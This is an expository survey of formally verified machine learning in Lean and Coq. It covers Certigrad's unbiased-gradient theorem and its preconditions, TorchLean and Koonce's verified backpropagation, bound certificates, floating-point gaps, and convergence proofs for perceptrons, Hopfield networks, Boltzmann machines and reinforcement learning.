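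The integrals in the theorem must exist too. If z is a standard normal draw and the cost is exp(z²), every sample has a finite cost, so the program runs without error. But the expected cost is infinite, so there is no gradient to estimate.

The last condition is that one can move the derivative inside each integral in the loss. Khajwal, Ong and Wagner (2023), in *Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing*, give a simple example where this fails. The goal is to maximize the average of

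−½θ² + (1 if s + θ ≥ 0, otherwise 0)

where s is a standard normal draw. Raising θ makes it more likely that the second term is 1, so the true gradient is −θ plus the normal density at θ. For any single draw, however, the second term is flat except at the jump, and its derivative is 0. The pathwise estimator therefore always returns −θ. It leads training to θ = 0, while the true maximum is near θ = 0.37. The average there is about 0.58, compared with 0.50 at θ = 0. Drawing more samples does not help, because the estimate is wrong by the same amount every time.

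Certigrad's theorem excludes this example because the second term has no derivative at s = −θ. Before a user can rely on the theorem, someone must check its four conditions for the user's model. Selsam and colleagues wrote a tactic that tries to prove these conditions automatically. Some of them are undecidable, so the tactic cannot always succeed, but the researchers expected most machine learning models to satisfy all four for simple reasons.

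Later evidence suggests that this was too optimistic, at least for models outside their own tests. *Smoothness Analysis for Probabilistic Programs with Application to Optimised Variational Inference* (2022) examines 14 example programs for Pyro, a library for probabilistic models. The programs' densities are often non-differentiable in many parameters, but in those cases they are still continuous. ReLU is a familiar example of such a function, with a kink at 0. Schulman and colleagues note that the pathwise estimator can still work for functions with kinks, as long as they are continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Many of these programs may therefore have unbiased gradients, but a theorem that requires a derivative for every possible draw does not cover them.

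### Two verified transformations

An unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to use, so developers often rewrite a model, normally by hand, to reduce the variance while keeping the same expected loss. Selsam and colleagues wrote two such transformations into Certigrad and proved once that each leaves the expected loss unchanged. They applied both to a variational autoencoder, a model from Kingma and Welling's *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013).

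A variational autoencoder learns to compress data and to generate more of it. For each image, one network (the encoder) computes a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every entry of a short code. The model draws the code z from normal distributions with these parameters, and a second network (the decoder) is trained to reconstruct the image from z. The loss is the expected reconstruction error plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of the code is from a standard normal distribution. If q is the density of the code and p is the standard normal density, the KL divergence is the average of log q(z) − log p(z).

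The first transformation replaces the sampled KL term with an exact formula. For a code with one entry, the formula is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), which equals ½ when μ = 1 and σ = 1. A single draw z = 1 + ε would give ½ + ε, which is correct on average but has variance 1. The imagined developer got a sign wrong in this sort of algebra, and with the verified transformation nobody has to redo it for each model.

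The second transformation, reparameterization, splits a node that draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ into three nodes. The first draws ε from a standard normal distribution, the second multiplies it by σ, and the third adds μ. The result has the same distribution, but the parameters no longer affect any random draw. Backpropagation can then use the pathwise estimate, which had the lower variance in the example with cost z². Kingma and Welling found the usual alternative, a score function estimate, too noisy to be practical for this kind of model.

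Reparameterization can also break a precondition. If z has mean θ and the cost jumps at z = 0, the original graph satisfies the condition of Schulman and colleagues. After reparameterization, θ reaches the jump through deterministic nodes, and the pathwise estimate is biased, as in the example from Khajwal and colleagues. The proof that the expected loss stays the same still holds, but it does not show that the new gradient estimate is unbiased. Selsam and colleagues therefore ran their tactic on the model after both transformations, and it proved that this model meets all four conditions.

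They then trained the model on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The encoder and decoder each had two layers, and ADAM, a popular variant of gradient descent, updated the weights. For comparison, they trained the same model with ADAM in TensorFlow, using two processor cores for each system. The loss fell at the same rate in both, and Certigrad took 7% longer per pass through the training data. The proofs add no time to training because Lean checks them once, beforehand.

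The MNIST result mainly shows that a verified system can be fast enough to use. It is also some evidence that the unverified parts work, but it covers one model, and similar loss curves would not rule out a small error.

### Axioms, rounding and Eigen

Certigrad's proof takes as axioms that the real numbers exist, that there is an integral with the usual properties, and that the derivatives of functions such as exp and log follow the standard rules. Its authors proved other facts from these axioms, such as the derivative of softplus. They argue that nobody seriously doubts the axioms, and that they were trying to find mistakes in software, not rebuild mathematics from its foundations.

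Some of the early axioms were false because, to save work, Selsam and colleagues knowingly left out conditions about when integrals exist. With a false axiom, one could in principle prove a faulty program correct, but they argued that a developer who isn't trying to cheat is extremely unlikely to do this by accident. *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* (2020), which uses Lean to verify other learning programs, summarizes their position similarly, saying that constructing the rest of the proof still removes mistakes even if the axioms contain errors that might make them inconsistent.

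Their later work partly supports them. After finishing the main proof, they repaired the axioms and carried the missing conditions through the whole development. This added two of the four preconditions, that the integrals exist and that derivatives can be moved inside them. The implementation did not change, so the false axioms had not hidden any bugs. But their original theorem did not exclude models like the one with the cost exp(z²), and a user who relied on it could have trusted gradient estimates for a loss that is infinite.

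Readers still have to trust the authors' judgment about the repaired axioms. A developer starting today could avoid most of these axioms. For example, *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean* (Shahin, 2026) builds derivatives of one-variable functions from rules already proved in Mathlib and automatically collects side conditions such as x ≠ 0.

Another limitation is that the theorem is about exact real numbers, while the program runs on floating-point numbers, which have limited size and precision. At x = 1,000, the corrected derivative of softplus, eˣ/(1 + eˣ), is almost exactly 1. But e¹⁰⁰⁰ is too large for a 64-bit floating-point number, so the computer divides infinity by infinity and returns "not a number". The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) returns 1 at the same x. The two formulas are equal for all real x, so both satisfy the specification and Lean would accept either.

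Selsam and colleagues admit that switching to floating-point numbers technically invalidates the specification. They argue that numerical errors are well understood, that others have shown how to verify floating-point programs, and that these errors differ in kind from the mistakes in algorithms and algebra they wanted to eliminate. The first two points are fair, but someone whose training run fails at x = 1,000 still has to look for the cause in the code that Certigrad proved correct. TorchLean, a later framework by George and colleagues, has the same gap for its gradient theorem but marks where exact numbers end and where unverified code begins.

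Most of the training time goes to multiplying matrices, so Certigrad also runs its matrix operations in Eigen, a fast C++ library, which it calls through a small amount of additional C++ code. Nobody proved that Eigen's operations agree with the ones in the Lean proof. If the connecting code transposed a matrix by mistake, the gradients would be wrong even though the theorem would still be true of the Lean version. Selsam and colleagues point out that developers who need more certainty could verify this code as well.

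They also defend incomplete verification. In hindsight, they had eliminated all the bugs they knew of well before they proved most of the lemmas or repaired the axioms. The method substantially increased their total workload, but they found the work less mentally demanding because Lean checked whether the parts fit together. They therefore expected developers to get many of the benefits from a partial proof with much less work. This was one team's experience with one system, with no comparison to a team that used ordinary testing.

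### What a correct gradient leaves open

The theorem does not limit how noisy the gradients are. In the example with cost z², adding 1,000 · (z − θ) to every estimate would leave the average unchanged, because z − θ has mean 0, so the new estimate would still satisfy the specification. But its variance would be about a million, and training with it would not work at any ordinary step size.

Even moderate noise can keep training from settling. With the pathwise estimate 2(θ + ε) and a fixed step size of 0.1, θ moves toward the minimum at 0 but keeps fluctuating around it, with a long-run standard deviation of about 0.33. Whether and how fast training converges depends on the noise, the step sizes and the shape of the loss, and the theorem does not restrict these enough to determine either. It also does not cover ADAM, the algorithm that uses each gradient to update the parameters.

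Finally, the gradient is correct for the loss the developer wrote. If the developer gives μ² the wrong sign in that loss, Certigrad computes unbiased gradients of the wrong loss, and no proof fails. Even with the right loss and correct gradients, a model trained on mislabeled or unrepresentative images may do badly on new ones.

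## TorchLean and verified differentiation on Mathlib's calculus

Certigrad's theorem relies on axioms about integrals and derivatives. Mathlib now contains proofs of the rules for derivatives, and two Lean projects from 2026 use them to verify backpropagation: TorchLean, by George and colleagues, and a book with accompanying code by Brett Koonce, which covers the layers of modern image classifiers.

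George and colleagues also wanted to fix a weakness in how people verify networks. A developer typically trains a network in a framework such as PyTorch, exports it to a file and gives the file to a verifier. If the exporter and the verifier treat some detail differently, such as how to pad the edges of an image, the verifier proves a property of a different network from the one in use. TorchLean uses a single Lean definition of the network for training, differentiation and verification.

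### One definition, several kinds of number

In TorchLean, a tensor's type includes its shape. A shape is either the shape of a single number or n copies of a smaller shape. A tensor whose shape is n copies of s is a function that takes an index below n and returns a tensor of shape s. For example, a 2 × 3 matrix takes the index 0 or 1 and returns a row of length 3. Lean rejects any network in which one layer's output shape differs from the next layer's input shape.

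Some mistakes leave the shape unchanged. Suppose a 3 × 3 table holds the scores of three images for three classes, and the programmer wants to add a bias for each class. Adding the biases along the wrong axis gives each image its own bias instead, but the result is still 3 × 3. PyTorch automatically copies the list of biases to the required size. In TorchLean the programmer has to write this step out, so a reader can at least see which axis it uses.

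TorchLean turns a network into a computation graph, stored as a list of nodes. Each node records its operation, the earlier nodes it reads and the shape of its output. The graph does not fix what kind of number flows through it, and TorchLean can evaluate it with several kinds. For a node that computes 3x, the results look like this:

| Kind of number | Input | Result | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
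| Exact real numbers | 0.1 | 0.3 | Theorems about derivatives |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.1, rounded | about 0.300000012 | Running the network |
| Intervals | between 0 and 0.1 | between 0 and 0.3 | Output ranges for a region of inputs |
| Affine bounds | x | at least 3x and at most 3x | Tighter output ranges |

Users write PyTorch-style programs, and TorchLean translates them into graphs. George and colleagues proved that, for a restricted language of forward computations, the graph returns the same result as the program or fails with the same error. They have not proved this for every program that TorchLean accepts.

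### Backpropagation as an adjoint

Let f be a function from lists of n numbers to lists of m numbers. Its Fréchet derivative at x is the linear map A for which

f(x + h) = f(x) + Ah + r(h)

where the error r(h) shrinks faster than h, meaning that |r(h)|/|h| tends to 0 as h does. In coordinates, A is the table of partial derivatives, with m rows and n columns. The adjoint of A, written Aᵀ, is the linear map in the opposite direction that satisfies

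Ah · y = h · Aᵀy

for all h and y, where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. For real matrices the adjoint is the transpose.

TorchLean's theorem concerns well-typed graphs, in which the inputs and output of every node have the shapes its operation requires. If every operation in such a graph G has a correct derivative rule, then for every input x and every list y of the same size as the output,

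backprop(G, x, y) = Aᵀy

where A is the Fréchet derivative at x of the function that G computes. The list y sets how much each output counts. A loss has only one output, and with y = 1 the result is its gradient.

The proof builds the graph up one node at a time, using the chain rule. Suppose the graph so far computes g, with derivative B at x, and the next step applies a function s, with derivative S at g(x). Let k = Bh + r(h) be the change in g(x) when x changes by h. Then

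s(g(x + h)) = s(g(x)) + Sk + q(k) = s(g(x)) + SBh + (S r(h) + q(k))

where q(k) is the error of S as an approximation to s. The term S r(h) shrinks faster than h because r(h) does. So does q(k), because it shrinks faster than k, and for small h the size of k is at most a constant times the size of h. The derivative of the combined function is therefore SB. To find its adjoint, move one map at a time across the dot product:

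SBh · y = Bh · Sᵀy = h · BᵀSᵀy

The backward pass applies Sᵀ first and Bᵀ second, so it visits the nodes in reverse order.

A new node also leaves the earlier values in place for later nodes to read. If v is the list of values so far and the node computes f(v), the step turns v into (v, f(v)). With A as the derivative of f at v, a change h becomes (h, Ah), and

(h, Ah) · (y, z) = h · y + Ah · z = h · (y + Aᵀz)

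So the backward pass has to add what arrives through the new node, Aᵀz, to what arrives by other routes, y.

With inputs w = 2 and x = 3, three operation nodes compute p = wx = 6, q = p² = 36 and r = p + q = 42. The backward pass starts with 1 at r. The addition passes 1 to both p and q. The square multiplies the 1 at q by 2p = 12 and adds the result to the 1 already at p, giving 13. The product then gives w the value 3 · 13 = 39 and x the value 2 · 13 = 26. Differentiating wx + (wx)² directly gives the same numbers. A program that overwrote the value at p instead of adding to it would return 36 for w.

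In Lean, George and colleagues separate the algebra from the calculus. They first prove the dot-product identity for the whole graph without using limits, then use Mathlib to show that the linear maps in it are derivatives.

The theorem still needs a derivative proof for each operation. The paper supplies these for linear layers, convolutions, tanh, softmax, layer normalization and many others. Anyone who adds an operation only has to prove that operation's derivative rule, and the theorem covers every graph that uses it. The project's more recent documentation, LeanDojo's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, reports that the operators with a fixed number of inputs have 166 numerical inputs in total, and that the gradient for each of these inputs has a proof. TorchLean rejects proofs of trivial statements, such as that a backward rule equals itself.

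### ReLU at zero

No derivative rule for ReLU can be correct at 0, because max(0, z) has no derivative there. For operations like this, TorchLean has a second version of the theorem, which applies at one point at a time and requires, for example, that every input to a ReLU be nonzero and every input to a logarithm be positive.

The program still has to return a value for ReLU's derivative at 0, usually 0. With this choice, backpropagation can be wrong even where the whole network has a derivative. For example, the network max(0, x) − max(0, −x) computes x, so its derivative is 1 everywhere. But at x = 0 both ReLUs pass back 0, and backpropagation returns 0 for the network. George and colleagues make no claim about derivatives at such points. They leave open whether the returned values are valid in more general theories of derivatives for functions with kinks.

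Exact zeros occur in practice. For example, a unit with a bias of 0, a common starting value, receives exactly 0 whenever its part of the image is completely black.

### Checking bounds that another program found

TorchLean can prove properties of a network over a whole region of inputs by evaluating the graph with intervals. A positive weight keeps the two ends of an interval in order, a negative weight swaps them, and ReLU applies max(0, ·) to each end. The earlier network max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which computes |x|, shows how this can give a loose bound. If x lies between −1 and 1, so does −x, so each ReLU returns a value between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. The actual maximum is 1, because x and −x cannot both be positive, but interval evaluation doesn't track that relationship.

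Affine bounds do keep track of this. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the ReLU lies on or below the line through its two endpoints, u(z − l)/(u − l), which here is (z + 1)/2. The first unit is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 and the second at most (1 − x)/2. The x cancels in the sum, which leaves an upper bound of exactly 1.

The line αz gives a valid lower bound for any α between 0 and 1. The best α depends on the property to be proved, and a verifier called α-CROWN searches for good values. The search is hard to verify, but its result is easy to check because every α in this range gives a valid bound. TorchLean therefore lets an outside program do the search and export a certificate, a file containing the bounds for every node.

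Lean then recomputes each node's bounds from those of the nodes that feed into it, and accepts any interval in the certificate that contains the recomputed one. For the |x| network, output bounds of 0 and 2.5 would pass. Bounds of 0 and 1 are also correct but would fail, because the interval rules cannot justify them. George and colleagues prove that if the input lies in its stated region and every interval follows from earlier ones by the rules, then every node's value lies in its interval. A classifier's prediction is therefore the same throughout the region if the lower bound on the predicted class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score.

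They tried these methods on 30 questions about a network that reads MNIST digits, in the format of an annual competition for verifiers:

| Method | Where it ran | Questions settled | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Lean | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| Affine bounds | Lean | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| Affine bounds with imported α values | Lean | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
| α-CROWN | Outside Lean, CPU | 13 of 30 | 8.39 s |
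| α-CROWN | Outside Lean, GPU | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

TorchLean counts the 13 answers from outside Lean only after Lean has checked their certificates. Even the six answers from Lean are the output of a program written in Lean, not theorems checked by the kernel, because the checks ran on ordinary 64-bit floating-point numbers, whose operations the kernel cannot inspect. LeanDojo draws this distinction too. A Lean proof requires a theorem that the checker is sound and kernel-checked evidence that it accepted the certificate.

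George and colleagues also tested a classifier with a single linear layer on 8 × 8 images of digits. It labeled 349 of 360 test images correctly. For 318 images, the checker confirmed that changing each input value by up to 0.02 could not change the label. The checker took an average of 0.032 milliseconds per image.

Exact rules for rounding make TorchLean much slower. In one search for flaws in a neural controller, a network that controls a physical system, one stage took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch. It took about 1,212 seconds with TorchLean's bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic, roughly 80,000 times as long.

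For larger runs, TorchLean therefore calls GPU code from outside Lean. The paper describes programs written in CUDA, Nvidia's GPU programming system, while the current version of TorchLean uses LibTorch, the C++ library behind PyTorch. Lean's theorems specify what each operation should compute, and tests compare the GPU's results with those specifications, but nobody has proved that the results always match.

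TorchLean includes a theorem that FlashAttention, a fast way to compute attention on GPUs, equals ordinary attention. But the Lean sketch printed in the paper defines FlashAttention as ordinary attention, so the equality holds by definition. The paper acknowledges that the theorem does not verify any GPU program.

The export problem also returns for anyone who starts from Python. TorchLean can now capture a PyTorch model's graph and check its structure and types, but according to LeanDojo, these checks do not prove that the graph matches the Python program.

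### Attention and normalization in Koonce's development

*Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU* (Koonce, 2026) proves that the backward pass of every layer is the transposed derivative of its forward pass. It then uses the chain rule to extend this result to five complete networks, including the image classifier ResNet-34 and the small vision transformer ViT-Tiny. George and colleagues prove the same result for single transformer layers, but list complete vision transformers and language models as not yet covered.

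In both attention and normalization, each output depends on many inputs at once. Layer normalization subtracts the mean m of its inputs and divides by their standard deviation, so that

yᵢ = (xᵢ − m)/s, where s = √(variance + ε)

Changing one input changes m and s, and through them every output. If gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to yᵢ, the derivative with respect to xᵢ has three terms:

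(gᵢ − mean(g) − yᵢ · mean(g · y))/s

The second term comes from the change in m and the third from the change in s. If all the gᵢ are equal, the result is 0 because the outputs always add up to 0. The small constant ε > 0 keeps s positive even when all the inputs are equal, so the derivative exists everywhere and the theorem needs no extra condition.

Attention compares items such as patches of an image, uses the softmax function to turn the resulting scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses the shares to form weighted averages. If s is the list of shares, a small change h in the scores changes each share sᵢ by sᵢ(hᵢ − s · h). With two shares of ½, raising the first score by 0.01 raises its share by 0.0025 and lowers the other by the same amount. Transformers run several such computations, called heads, in parallel. Koonce proves the backward rule for one head and extends it to all of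 them.

### From thirty axioms to none

Koonce's early versions assumed much of this. Version 0.5.2 of *Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU*, which credits Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code as co-author, had 45 theorems and 30 project axioms in addition to Lean's three standard axioms. An appendix to Koonce's book, *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, sorts the 30 into three groups. Eight were general rules of calculus, such as the chain rule. About eleven gave the derivatives of particular operations, such as softmax. The other eleven or so assumed that an entire layer, such as convolution or attention, had a correct backward pass. For these layers, even the forward function was only a name with no definition, so no one could have derived the backward pass.

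By version 0.5.5, *Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU* had no project axioms left and had grown to 72 theorems. Koonce now defined partial derivatives through Mathlib's Fréchet derivative, so Mathlib's theorems could replace the assumed rules of calculus. Convolution became an explicit sum of products, which can be differentiated term by term. Version 0.8.0 still has no project axioms. Koonce also runs Lean's kernel separately on 49 of the theorems and allows only the three standard axioms, so the run would fail if any of those theorems relied on an overlooked assumption.

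A theorem can be uninformative even when the count is zero. For ReLU, max-pooling and a small network built with ReLU, Koonce removed the axiom by defining the backward pass as whatever Mathlib's derivative gives, so the theorem that the two agree is true by definition. Where a function is not differentiable, Mathlib sets its entire derivative to 0. For a ReLU layer with inputs (0, 5) and incoming gradient (1, 1), this backward pass therefore returns (0, 0), while the GPU program returns (0, 1).

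Koonce has separate, nontrivial theorems for points where no input to a ReLU is 0. Near such a point, each unit either returns 0 or passes its input through unchanged, so the layer equals a fixed linear map whose derivative is already in Mathlib.

### From a derivative rule to GPU code

Even an informative theorem about derivatives does not guarantee that the GPU computes them correctly. Koonce's Lean code generates a training program in StableHLO, a text format for tensor operations, and a compiler translates it for the GPU. In version 0.5.2, the generator and the proofs were separate, so the theorems could not rule out a mistake in the generator. Certigrad's theorems likewise could not rule out a mistake in its link to Eigen.

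*Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* explains that later versions connect the proved derivatives to the StableHLO code through a data structure. The backward pass is a Lean value built from a few operations, such as multiplying by a matrix or setting entries to 0 where a ReLU was off. One function interprets this value as mathematics, and a theorem states that the result is the proved derivative, again assuming for ReLU that no input is 0. Another function prints the same value as StableHLO, one operation at a time. In version 0.8.0, this connection covers the parameter updates for every network in the book's main chapters.

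Nobody has proved that the printer writes the right text for each operation, and a proof would first need a formal definition of what StableHLO text means. The compiler is also unverified. Koonce tests both by comparing compiled programs with a separate calculation in NumPy, a Python library, and the results agree to about one part in a million. Koonce also trains the same networks with JAX, a machine learning library from Google that computes its own gradients. Six of the networks were compared this way on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs. One of them was trained in two ways, making seven comparisons, and the accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points in each. Another network, MobileNetV4, ended a quarter of a point ahead of its JAX counterpart.

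The comparisons with JAX also showed that the code for choosing a network's initial weights inferred the wrong shapes for some transformer layers, an error that no theorem about gradients could have revealed.

### Exact theorems and rounded arithmetic

Like Certigrad's theorem, the derivative theorems in both projects are about exact real numbers, but the networks run on rounded ones. The difference can invalidate a correct proof. Suppose a network computes

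max(0, x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

For every real x between 0.5 and 1, the output is x, so one can prove that it is at least 0.5. But just above 16,777,216 (2²⁴), 32-bit floating-point numbers are 2 apart, so the sum x + 16,777,216 rounds to 16,777,216 and the network returns 0 when run.

Trained networks rarely have such large biases, but smaller errors can matter near the boundary between two classes. George and colleagues cite *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), in which Jia and Rinard exploited rounding errors to find small changes to certain images that altered the label, although a verifier had reported that no such changes existed.

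TorchLean has two models of 32-bit arithmetic. One reproduces the floating-point standard bit by bit, including infinities and "not a number". The other computes each operation exactly and then rounds, which is easier to reason about. George and colleagues prove that the two agree for basic arithmetic as long as nothing overflows or becomes "not a number". The second model lets one track the error through the graph. If the inputs to a node are close to their exact values, a lemma for its operation bounds the error in its output. A robustness proof carries over to the rounded network if the gap between the top two scores is larger than the errors in both scores combined.

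Applying this to a real chip still requires assuming that the chip follows the model. GPUs may add numbers in a different order from run to run, which changes the rounding. The standard does not specify exact results for functions such as exp and tanh.

The error bounds can also be too loose to use. Koonce derived them for an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 512 units, trained to 97.8% accuracy. The theorem guarantees that each class score is within 5,100 of its exact value. In a run, the largest difference was 0.000016. The theorem can certify a label only if the winning score is more than 10,200 above every other score. For a single update to a weight in the last layer, the theorem allows an error of up to 1.25, although the largest weight in the network is 0.52.

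These bounds are so large because they assume that every weight and value is as large as allowed and that all errors add up in the same direction. Koonce concludes that for larger networks it is better to calculate an error bound from the values in a particular run.

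## Proofs that training converges

A program may compute every gradient correctly and still never reach good weights. Researchers have formally proved that training succeeds for several simple models. The oldest of these theorems is about the perceptron, a model of a single neuron that Frank Rosenblatt invented in 1957.

### The perceptron

A perceptron has a list of weights w and predicts the label +1 or −1 from the sign of w · x. Training goes through the examples repeatedly. Whenever the prediction for an example (x, y) is wrong, or w · x is 0, training replaces w by w + yx. It stops after a full pass without mistakes.

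The convergence theorem assumes that the data are linearly separable, meaning that some fixed weights classify every example correctly. If u is those weights scaled to length 1, the margin γ is the smallest value of y(u · x) over all examples. R is the length of the longest x. Training that starts from w = 0 makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes.

The proof bounds the length of w after k mistakes from both sides. Each mistake adds y(u · x) to u · w, which is at least γ, so u · w is at least kγ. Since u has length 1, w must be at least kγ long. On the other hand,

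|w + yx|² = |w|² + 2y(w · x) + |x|² ≤ |w|² + R²

because y(w · x) is at most 0 whenever the perceptron makes a mistake. After k mistakes, |w|² is therefore at most kR². Together the bounds give k²γ² ≤ kR², so k ≤ (R/γ)².

Suppose x = (4, 3) has the label +1 and x = (3, 4) has the label −1. Both have length 5, and the best u is (1, −1)/√2, with margin 1/√2. The theorem's bound is 25/0.5 = 50 mistakes, but training makes only two. The first changes w to (4, 3), and the second changes it to (1, −1), which classifies both examples correctly.

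Murphy, Gray and Stewart (2017), in *Verified Perceptron Convergence Theorem*, formalized the perceptron convergence theorem in Coq without adding any axioms. Coq accepts only functions that always terminate, but perceptron training never stops on data that are not linearly separable, so their program takes a maximum number of passes as an input. They proved that for separable data, any large enough maximum lets the program finish, and that the weights it returns classify every training example correctly. To count mistakes, they wrote a second version that lists the misclassified examples, and proved that it finishes exactly when the original does. The final theorem does not give an explicit number of passes. Readers can compute one from the proof only if they already know a set of separating weights.

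The number can be large. On a dataset of 150 iris flowers, training took four passes. On 208 sonar readings of rocks and metal cylinders, it took 275,227:

| Program | Numbers | Time on the sonar data |
|---|---|---|
| Coq, translated to Haskell | Exact fractions | 95.4 hours |
| The same, with optimized translation | Exact fractions | 2.14 hours |
| C++ | Exact fractions | 6.56 hours |
| C++ | Floating point | 48.8 seconds |

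The floating-point program was by far the fastest, but rounding errors made it return weights that misclassified 2 of the 208 examples. Murphy and colleagues knew of no convergence proof, even on paper, that accounts for rounding. They suggest using fast, unverified code to search for the weights and a verified program to check them. The check took 0.3 seconds on this data. This approach doesn't guarantee that training will finish, but users can trust any weights that pass the check.

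### Hopfield networks and Boltzmann machines

In *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines*, Cipollina, Karatarakis and Wiedijk (2025) use Lean to study networks whose neurons influence each other. In a Hopfield network, each neuron has the value +1 or −1, and each pair of neurons is connected by one weight that applies in both directions. An update picks one neuron and sets it to +1 if the weighted sum of the other neurons' values is at least its threshold, and to −1 otherwise. The weights stay fixed during updates, so the convergence theorem is about how the network settles after training.

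The proof uses an energy,

E = −½ Σ wᵤᵥsᵤsᵥ + Σ θᵤsᵤ

where sᵤ is the value of neuron u, θᵤ is its threshold, and the first sum runs over all ordered pairs of different neurons. If a neuron with weighted input N changes from s to s′, the energy changes by (s − s′)(N − θᵤ). A switch to −1 happens only when N is below the threshold, so it lowers the energy. A switch to +1 either lowers the energy or leaves it the same, and in that case the number of +1 neurons goes up. The network can therefore never return to a state it has left. With n neurons there are only 2ⁿ states, so the changes must stop.

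The Hebbian rule stores given patterns by setting each weight wᵤᵥ to the sum of pᵤpᵥ over all patterns p, with thresholds of 0. Suppose the only pattern is (1, 1, −1, −1) and the network starts at (−1, 1, −1, −1). The first neuron receives an input of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and switches to +1. This lowers the energy from 0 to −6 and restores the pattern.

Suppose that in a network of four neurons, the update rule would change only the first. If that neuron never gets a turn, the network never reaches a stable state. Cipollina and colleagues therefore had to add a condition that textbooks often omit, which is that every neuron must get a turn infinitely often. If the neurons take turns in a fixed order, a network of n neurons reaches a stable state within n · 2ⁿ updates, which is 64 for four neurons and more than 10³² for a hundred.

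The network may also settle on the wrong pattern. In the example, (−1, −1, 1, 1) is stable too, although it was not stored. Stored patterns are all stable if they are orthogonal (every two have dot product 0) and there are fewer of them than neurons. Otherwise they can interfere with each other.

A Boltzmann machine updates its neurons at random. Each update sets a neuron to 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(ΔE/T)) and otherwise to 0, where ΔE is the energy with the neuron at 1 minus the energy with it at 0, and T is a temperature. The state keeps changing, but the probability of each state approaches a limit proportional to e^(−E/T), where E is the energy of that state. Cipollina and colleagues proved that this limit is the only distribution that the updates leave unchanged. The proof needed the Perron–Frobenius theorem about matrices without negative entries, which nobody had formalized in Lean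 4. The proof does not establish how many updates are needed to get close to the limit.

Training a Boltzmann machine changes the weights to make a given pattern p more probable. The derivative of the log probability of p with respect to wᵤᵥ is

(pᵤpᵥ − average of sᵤsᵥ)/T

where the average is over the network's own limiting distribution. Cipollina and colleagues proved this formula. They also proved that the loss, minus the log probability of p, is convex, meaning that on a straight line between two settings of the weights it never rises above the line joining its values at the ends. A small enough step along the gradient lowers the loss, unless the gradient is already 0.

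The formal results do not yet cover what happens over many training steps. For a single pattern, no best weights exist. With one neuron, T = 1 and the pattern "on", the loss is log(1 + e^θ), which keeps falling toward 0 as the threshold θ decreases, without reaching it. Larger networks have the same problem, because with finite weights every state has a positive probability. The results also leave out hidden neurons, which give Boltzmann machines much of their flexibility, and training on several patterns.

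### How fast gradient methods converge

Theorems about many gradient steps usually assume that the loss is convex and L-smooth, meaning its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. The earlier one-weight loss (2a − 6)² meets both conditions with L = 8, and gradient descent on it converged for step sizes below 1/4, which is 2/L. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) cites Optlib, a Lean library with proofs for gradient descent and Nesterov's faster variant, both without randomness.

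Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta (2026), in *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research*, used AI to find a new gradient method and to work out exact formulas for another, which researchers had known only as numerical values. The AI also found convergence proofs for both, and Lean checked the main theorems. Both methods use earlier gradients as well as the current one. For an L-smooth convex loss f with a minimum at x*, the first method guarantees after N steps that

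|∇f(x_N)|² ≤ 47.3 · L² · |x₀ − x*|²/(N + 1)⁴

where 47.3 is a rounded value. Going from 9 steps to 99 makes this bound 10,000 times smaller. But a small gradient does not guarantee a small loss, since a convex loss can be nearly flat far from its minimum.

The second method also assumes strong convexity, which means that f curves upward at least as much as a parabola with second derivative μ > 0. It guarantees

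f(x_N) − f(x*) ≤ 4(1 − √(μ/L))^(2N) · (f(x₀) − f(x*))

If L is 100 times μ, each step multiplies the bound by 0.81, so 73 steps reduce the gap to the minimum by a factor of at least a million. Neither theorem covers the Boltzmann machine with one pattern, because its loss has no minimum x*.

### Random steps in reinforcement learning

Most training uses noisy gradients from small batches of data. Zhang handles noise for two algorithms from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring. Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate, for every state and action, of the total future reward, where a reward t steps away counts ρᵗ times its size for some ρ < 1. If the program takes action a in state s, receives the reward r and ends up in state s′, it changes one entry:

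Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + ρ · max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a))

The maximum is over all actions b, and α is the step size. With ρ = 0.9, α = 0.1, a reward of 1 and a best next estimate of 10, an old estimate of 5 becomes 5.5. The other algorithm, linear TD, estimates how good each state is under a fixed way of choosing actions. Its estimate for state s is w · x(s), where x(s) is a list of features of the state, and it learns w.

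Zhang proves in Lean that, with probability 1, the Q-learning table converges to the optimal values and the linear TD weight vector w converges to a solution w* with an explicit formula. Both results assume a finite number of states. The linear TD result also requires that every state be reachable from every other, that the sequence of states be aperiodic, and that the step size shrink like 1/n^ν for some ν between 2/3 and 1.

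With a constant step size, noise can keep the estimates moving forever, as in Certigrad's example with cost z². Step sizes that shrink too quickly can stop the estimates short of the minimum. Suppose the loss is θ², the gradients are exact and the n-th step has size 1/(4n²). The n-th step then multiplies θ by 1 − 1/(2n²), and θ converges to about 36% of its starting value instead of to 0.

The proof tracks V, the squared distance from w to w*, using a theorem by Robbins and Siegmund. Suppose the expected next value of V, given everything so far, is at most (1 + aₙ)V + bₙ − cₙ, where aₙ, bₙ and cₙ are never negative and the aₙ and the bₙ each have a finite sum. Then, with probability 1, V converges and the cₙ have a finite sum. In the simplest case, bₙ comes from noise and is proportional to α², while cₙ comes from learning and is proportional to αV. For the allowed step sizes, the sum of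 α² is finite but the sum of α is infinite, so V must converge to 0. Successive states depend on each other, which complicates the noise, so Zhang looks at w only at selected times.

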